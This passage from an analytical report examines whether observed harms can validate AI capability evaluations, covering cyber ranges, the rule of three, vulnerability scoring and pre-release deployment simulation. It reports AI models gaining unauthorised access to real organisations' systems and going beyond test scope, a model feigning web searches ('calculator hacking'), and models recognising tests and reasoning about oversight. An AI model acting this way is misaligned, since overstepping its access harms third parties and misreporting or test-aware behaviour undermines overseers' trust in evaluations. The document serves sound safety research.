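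Direct tests make the bottom end of the range much more likely. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, after the campaign, never completed the weak network in the institute's tests. The attackers used an older version of Claude that was probably no better on its own. They may have found weak points in strong organisations, needed far fewer steps to steal data than a full takeover requires, or relied heavily on their own skill. An analyst with only the record of the intrusions could not have narrowed the range this way.

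### What a usable curve would need

Plotting a curve requires more than two targets, ranked by resistance. Expert judgement may not be enough to rank them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes results on real software and hardware, which the security firm had sorted into four grades of difficulty.

| Grade | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 10 |
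| Medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | – |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. The odds ratios in the last column are a second reason for caution. In the standard model of a test, P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability and b is the difficulty. If the sharpness a is constant, replacing one system with a more able one multiplies the odds of success by the same factor at every difficulty. Here the factor ranges from 2.4 to 10. Chance could explain some of this variation, as could the mix of different kinds of challenge within each grade, but a single number for hacking ability doesn't fit these results well. It would be better to rank targets by how often a fixed group of models beats them, and then check whether the ranking holds for new models.

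A scale of resistance would help evaluators apply existing capability ratings. One of OpenAI's criteria for rating a model's cyber capability "Critical" is that the model can devise and carry out a novel attack on "hardened targets" given only a high-level goal. The institute thinks its Zero Energy results support this rating for both Astra models. Without an agreed scale, two evaluators could disagree about whether a given network counts as hardened.

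Active defenders are the most important missing condition. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's security team stopped them, which a test on an unwatched network could not have predicted. A test with defenders would need separate probabilities for getting in, staying unnoticed and doing damage. The institute plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. It also plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. This would remove the ambiguity that the setup error created. Human defenders will be hard to standardise because a team that has seen one attack is better prepared for the next.

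Human skill on the attacking side should be a separate input. The simplest way to include it is to add a term to the same formula:

P(breach) = σ(a(θ + h − b))

Here θ is the ability of the AI system, h is what the human operators add, and b is the resistance of the network. Even if an analyst knew b exactly, a breach would be evidence only about θ + h. To separate θ from h, researchers could have experts alone, the AI alone, and then both together attack the same network. The gain people get from the AI is called uplift. Simply adding θ and h may well be wrong, because an expert who can spot a credential the model made up probably gets more out of the same model than a novice does.

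The curve would also need regular updating because companies, unlike barns, can respond to news of a new threat. The National Cyber Security Centre reacted to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. If the typical company became as well defended as Zero Energy, a breach of a typical company would imply a much more capable attacker than it does now. Testers could handle this by keeping the old networks unchanged, so that they can compare models over the years, and by dating each new network to show which period's defences it represents.

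The starting probabilities also go out of date. The institute found that the best downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. An analyst who gave the high level a 10% chance one year might have to give it a much higher chance the next.

### Harms without a test target

Simulated networks make good targets because researchers can copy, attack and restore them without hurting anyone. Researchers can partly test some other harms this way. The AI Security Institute's second range, Cooling Tower, is for attacks on industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed at first because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure was no evidence about how it would do on the industrial part. The institute reports that a later version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

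Fraud is harder to test than cyberattacks. Companies already send their own staff fake scam emails and count how many people click, but this only measures resistance to one email. A romance scam may take months to win someone's trust, and no experimenter could let volunteers lose their savings. Election manipulation has no test target, because researchers can't run the same election twice, once with the AI system and once without it.

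Self-harm after long conversations with a chatbot is probably the clearest case of harm that can't be calibrated against test targets. Researchers can't expose vulnerable people to dangerous replies to find out how many it takes to injure them. They can have another AI model play a distressed user, but that model can't be harmed, so the test measures only the chatbot's replies. A person's resistance also changes over weeks with sleep, treatment and company, and researchers can't return someone to an earlier state to repeat a test.

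Even if such a study were acceptable, it would need an enormous number of people. If one user in 100,000 came to harm, a trial with 10,000 participants would have about a 90% chance of recording no cases. Researchers can still count dangerous replies in tests and compare injury rates before and after a company changes its model. But neither method gives the probability that a particular person will come to harm after a particular series of replies. An analyst would need that probability to infer the chatbot's hazard level from an injury.

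## Whether observed harms can validate capability evaluations

Before release, developers and outside testers measure what AI models can do, and records of harm might help check those tests. A test has predictive validity to the degree that its scores forecast what they are meant to. Radar provides this kind of check on tornado ratings.

### What a validation would need

To validate an evaluation, someone has to make a numerical forecast before release, state the exposure it covers, and count the outcomes afterwards under a definition fixed in advance. For example, a developer might forecast that a chatbot will recommend a dangerous dose in 1 of every 10,000 conversations about medicine, or 100 in a million. If auditors later found 480 in a million such conversations, the forecast would be too low by a factor of about five. If nobody knew the number of conversations, the 480 dangerous answers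 could not be used to test the forecast.

Developers rarely make claims about risk that can be tested against observed harms. Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not routinely make standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it warned that the fallout could be severe if hacking ability like the model's spread. The warning is reasonable, but it can't be tested because it gives no rate or date.

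### Can do it, will do it, will cause harm

An evaluation can support three different claims about a system, and harm data bear on each of them differently.

| Claim | Example | What harm data can show |
|---|---|---|
| It can do it | The model can break into a company's network | One well-documented case proves it, but an absence of cases rarely disproves it |
| It will do it | The chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1 of 10,000 conversations | Little, unless someone also counts the dangerous answers that hurt nobody |
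| It will cause harm | Dangerous answers will injure 20 people this year | A complete count of injuries tests it directly |

Most capability evaluations support only the first claim. To forecast harm, an analyst also needs to know the system's propensity, exposure and safeguards, and the vulnerability of its targets. A mistake about any of these could make the forecast wrong even if the evaluation was correct.

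Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

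Those nine runs prove that the model can do such things. The rate in that setting was 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%. That figure doesn't measure the rate in public use, where most requests aren't hacking tasks and the model has safeguards.

### Why one harm counts for more than silence

One well-documented case of a system doing something refutes the claim that it can't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's testing partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

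In one of the four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real system. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Opus 4.6 failed in all ten attempts to take over even a weakly defended network. Those failures didn't rule out a real break-in, because a single intrusion may require far fewer steps than a complete takeover.

An incident can refute a claim that an AI system can't do something only if it is documented well enough to show that the system did that thing itself. The espionage campaign that used Claude in 2025 would not refute the claim that Claude can't breach a company without expert help, because skilled people directed the operation.

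The absence of observed harm is much weaker evidence than its presence. Perhaps nobody tried to cause harm, the safeguards worked, the attackers chose another model, or the harm happened and nobody recorded it. Even when someone did try and every outcome is known, a short run of failures doesn't rule out a substantial success rate. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

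### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple rule for zero events. If something could have happened on n independent occasions and never did, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3 ÷ n. The rule comes from finding the probability p at which n quiet occasions in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For a small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so np is about 3. The approximation is good when n is large, but for ten attempts it gives 30% instead of the exact 26%.

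Suppose an evaluator predicts that a system will cause 1 harm per million attempts at misuse, and criminals make 100,000 attempts without causing any harm. By the rule of three, the true rate is probably below 3 in 100,000, or 30 per million. The prediction is far below that limit, so the absence of harm doesn't contradict it.

Safeguards weaken the evidence further. If the prediction describes the system without safeguards, and the safeguards stop 95% of harms, the expected number is:

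100,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 0.05 = 0.005

If the prediction is an average of 0.005 harmful incidents, the chance of seeing no harm is e^(−0.005), or 99.5%. If the system were incapable of the harm, the chance would be 100%. An analyst who considered the two possibilities equally likely beforehand would, after seeing no harm, still give the prediction a 49.9% chance of being right.

| Attempts | Share of harms stopped | Expected harms | Chance of seeing none |
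|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 95% | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| 10 million | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 60 million | 95% | 3 | 5% |

It would take 60 million attempts with no recorded harm to cast serious doubt on the prediction, or 600 million if only a tenth of harms were recorded.

A single harm would be much more informative than none. If the expected number was 0.005 and one harm occurred, either the predicted rate was too low, the safeguards were worse than their tests suggested, or the evaluator was unlucky. Bad luck can't be ruled out entirely, because an analyst who tracked 200 such predictions should expect about one harm even if every prediction was correct.

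The rule of three also assumes that someone would have noticed any event that occurred. Anthropic found three of its four intrusions by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. That search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access, including the one with the fourth intrusion. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as severe. The second search is much better evidence of absence than the first. But 4 in 481 million is not a meaningful intrusion rate, since Claude probably had neither a hacking task nor internet access in most of those transcripts.

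### How well severity scores predict attacks on software

Computer security researchers have tested a widely used danger score against what attackers later did. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score depends on how hard a flaw is to exploit and how much damage an attacker could do with it. Scores of 7 or more are "High" or "Critical". Companies often use these scores to decide which flaws to fix first, because they can't fix every flaw. One study of hundreds of companies found they typically fixed about 15% of their open flaws in a month.

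Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, tested CVSS against the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. They trained the third version of EPSS on data up to the end of October 2022, scored every flaw published as of 1 December, and compared the scores with the attacks that sensors around the world detected over the following 30 days. Although they ran the test retrospectively, it has all the parts of a validation: a forecast that used no later data, a complete list of about 192,000 flaws, and a count of the attacks that followed.

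They measured coverage, the share of attacked flaws that a strategy would have fixed, and efficiency, the share of fixed flaws that attackers went on to attack. With the effort held at about 15% of all flaws, the results were:

| Which flaws to fix | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 9.1 or more | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| Highest scores on EPSS version 2 | 69.9% | 18.5% |
| Highest scores on EPSS version 3 | 90.4% | 24.1% |

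Fixing 15% of flaws at random would cover about 15% of the attacked ones, so CVSS did roughly twice as well as chance. To cover 82% of attacked flaws, a company would have had to fix 58.1% of all flaws (about 110,000) using CVSS, or 7.3% (just under 14,000) using EPSS.

The area under the precision-recall curve, a summary measure with a maximum of 1, is 0.051 for CVSS and 0.78 for EPSS. Sensors detected attacks on nearly 8,000 flaws that month, about 4% of the total, so a random ranking would score about 0.04, and CVSS was barely better than chance on this measure. EPSS also has a Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, of 0.016. Low Brier scores are easier to get for rare events, and giving every flaw a 4% chance would score about 0.04, but the EPSS error is less than half of that.

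### What EPSS learned from observed attacks

EPSS improved as its developers added data. The original version used only 16 variables. With it, users could match the coverage of a CVSS cut-off of 7 by fixing 1,091 flaws instead of 2,773, according to *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019). Version 3 uses 1,477 variables, including the flaw's age, its vendor, whether anyone has published code for attacking it, and the components of its CVSS score. Jacobs and colleagues had 6.4 million records of attack activity, each for one flaw on one day, covering 12,243 flaws over six and a half years.

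Severity is therefore a useful input to a forecast, but a poor forecast by itself. CVSS describes what an attacker could do with a flaw, and attackers don't exploit most of the flaws it rates as severe. A capability evaluation has the same limitation when someone treats it as a forecast of harm. EPSS does forecast exploitation, but *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that it doesn't estimate the impact of an attack or allow for a particular organisation's defences. Defenders therefore often use both scores together, according to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026).

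Even this unusually good test does not measure harm, because EPSS forecasts the attacks that sensors detect. Jacobs and colleagues counted any recorded attempt, even if it failed or the targeted machine did not have the flaw. Their sensors mostly detect attacks that match known descriptions, so a flaw that attackers exploited in a new way could be counted as unexploited.

The closest equivalent to an incident database in software security is a US government list of flaws with confirmed exploitation. In one December, attackers targeted about 53% of the flaws on the list, but these made up only 5.9% of all the flaws they targeted. Someone who judged the danger of software from that list alone would have missed most of the flaws under attack.

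Researchers can't yet build an equivalent of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) for AI harm. The AI Incident Database has too few incidents for each system and kind of harm, and it doesn't record attempts. A system's behaviour is a better candidate than harm for the outcome to predict, because developers can count it in their logs.

### Forecasts of how a model will behave

OpenAI has run a test of this kind on its own models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The rate of misbehaviour in these replies was the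 forecast, which the researchers checked after release by running the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, deployed between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, though the forecasts included an improvement made to the method after the model's release. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they did the whole exercise retrospectively.

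The usual alternative to the simulation is to test each model on difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on kinds of forbidden content whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 92% of cases, while testing on difficult prompts did so in 54%, little better than chance.

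That 54% casts doubt on using such tests to measure trends, as in the worked example of chatbots and self-harm. But the comparison is small, covering at most 27 cases from nine kinds of forbidden content and three releases.

Across 60 pairs of a model and a kind of misbehaviour, the simulation's forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with observed rates on a logarithmic scale, and most were within a factor of two to five. But a forecaster can get a high correlation just by knowing which kinds of misbehaviour are common, because some are always far more common than others. A fairer comparison is with a naive forecast that rates will not change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat the naive forecast on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation did better on 8.

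The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

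The study is the best available evidence that a pre-release test can forecast what a model will do in use. It doesn't measure harm, since nobody followed up with the users. The same grader scored both the forecast and the outcome, so both miss any misbehaviour it can't detect. The conversations also exclude business customers, uploaded files and OpenAI's coding agent, where some of the more serious incidents might occur.

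### Models that recognise a test

Forecasts can also fail because a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The model reasoned about its oversight in 62–76% of cases in alignment tests, compared with 0.12% in real use. Simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on all the measures.

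If a model recognises a traditional test, a low rate of misbehaviour in that test is weak evidence of a low rate in use, although recognising the test doesn't prove that the model changes its behaviour. The simulation's forecasts are credible because they were checked against real conversations.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. In 64% of cases, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. Their predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. An independent evaluator could therefore make rough forecasts, but would need the developer to publish the real rates to check them.

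### Behaviour too rare to see in a test

The worst failures may be too rare to appear in a simulation of 1 million conversations. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The simulation would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each query's probability of producing a behaviour, instead of waiting for the behaviour to happen. Most of the dangerous queries have a tiny probability of producing it, but the highest probability among them is likely to rise as people send more queries. The paper found that the largest probabilities grow predictably, so a developer can extrapolate to larger numbers of queries.

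In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the most dangerous query gets the model to produce instructions for a toxic chemical 1 time in a million. In a test of 10,000, the most dangerous one does so 1 time in 100,000. If the pattern continues, a million queries should include one that does so 1 time in 1,000. Someone who repeated that query all day would probably get the instructions, even though the developer never saw them in testing.

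The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as the test used, for behaviours that included help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power. Evaluators can therefore test a claim about rare behaviour even when they have too few queries to observe any failures. But extrapolation assumes that the larger set of queries resembles the smaller one, and determined criminals may write queries that no tester thought of. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a growing number of related methods, some for failures caused by unusual queries and others for failures that occur by chance when a model answers the same query many times.

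### Two reviews of Anthropic's claims

Forecasts of dangerous ability have had no comparable test, but outsiders have reviewed two of Anthropic's claims. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability. It distinguishes finding a flaw in software from writing code that exploits it.

To measure exploitation ability, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview's ability had jumped, but the comparison uses only test results, so it doesn't show how well any of the tests predict attacks.

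Epoch measured a real-world outcome for the ability to find software flaws. It counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations and found that the number exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. These increases do not by themselves confirm the forecast, because search effort had also changed. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for partners to search their software, and nobody has published how much searching they did before and after. A 262% increase means 3.6 times as many flaws, so if the organisations searched four times as hard, they found slightly fewer flaws per unit of effort than before.

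The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too, and that its practical advantage may be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. To settle how much better it is than an older model, someone would have to run both on the same code with the same budget.

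METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the broader claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, pose a low risk of catastrophe. The report supports this partly by arguing that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This argument relies on an absence of observed problems, and the report itself lists reasons for caution, such as the possibility that capabilities and propensities change suddenly as models grow.

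Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication but removed nothing from it.

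If models have done no great harm because they lack the capability, their good record will stop being reassuring once they gain it. METR already has trouble determining the limits of what models can do. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities.

### The dispute over low observed harm

In May 2026, a month after the release of Mythos Preview, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* reported that some people in cybersecurity considered the wider reaction overblown. Epoch recounts a more specific argument that others made. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, and no catastrophe followed its launch. They reasoned that if the benchmarks measured real danger, some harm should have followed.

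The comparison with GPT-5.5 is better evidence than the lack of observed harm from Mythos Preview, because only about 50 organisations could use that model. Epoch AI replies that some of the benchmark results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, and others from tests on which both models scored near the maximum. Newer tests show a clear gap between the two models. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin gives 50/50 odds that they have been, even though he had made an explainer video about the model's dangers.

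A month without a catastrophe is weak evidence about any model's hazard level. If the chance of a catastrophe were 20% a year, a given month would still pass without one 98% of the time. A lack of smaller attacks would be more informative because they should be more frequent, but nobody had forecast their number.

People who trust the evaluations explain the low harm in several ways. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits safeguards, at least for biology. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he says the company has seen worrying results in trials of how much its models help people with biology, and has blocked potential attempts to use them for bioweapons. Blocked attempts are evidence that some people try, but they don't show how many would have succeeded, and most people who ask a chatbot about a weapon probably couldn't build one.

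Limited access is another explanation, though it may only postpone the harm. According to Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) believe that powerful hacking abilities can no longer be kept out of malicious hands. A shortage of skill could also delay harm. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users still needed people to direct such models and check their results.

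These explanations are plausible, and precautions do tend to be strongest on the most dangerous models. But together they can explain any lack of observed harm, so their supporters should have to say what they would expect to see if the explanations were wrong.

### Data that would separate the explanations

| Explanation for low harm | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations overstate the danger | Most attacks fail even without safeguards | Blocked requests, rerun in a sealed copy of the target |
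| Safeguards work | Many blocked requests would have succeeded | The same reruns, and harm during lapses in the safeguards |
| Limited access works | Harm rises once anyone can get a similar model | Attacks over time, with the model used in each |
| Attackers lack skill | Skilled groups cause most of the early harm | Investigations of who carried out each attack |

The reruns would be the most useful, because they bear directly on both main positions. Suppose a developer's safeguards block 2,000 requests for help in breaking into a network (these numbers are invented). Testers take a random 200, build copies of the kinds of network the users wanted to attack, and let the model continue without safeguards. If it breaks in 60 times, the safeguards probably prevented about 600 break-ins. If it breaks in twice, they probably prevented about 20, and the sceptics would have a good case that the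 evaluations exaggerate. The estimate would leave out criminals whom the safeguards deterred from asking, and the copies would have to be as well defended as the real networks.

Lapses in safeguards offer a natural experiment. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological misuse. If misuse was no more common or successful during the gap than afterwards, that classifier may not have been preventing much. But there may have been very few serious attempts during the gap, in which case the rule of three applies again, and people would have had to know about the gap to exploit it.

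The explanation based on limited access predicts most precisely when attacks should rise. If downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months, models as good at hacking as Mythos Preview was in April 2026 should have become available to everyone between August and November, and attacks should have risen from about then. If they didn't, the evaluations may have overstated the danger, or defenders may have used the delay to fix the flaws, as Anthropic intended. Testers could distinguish these possibilities by running the downloadable models against the April and current versions of the software. If the models broke into the old versions but not the new ones, the evaluations were right about the danger and the delay gave defenders time to remove it.
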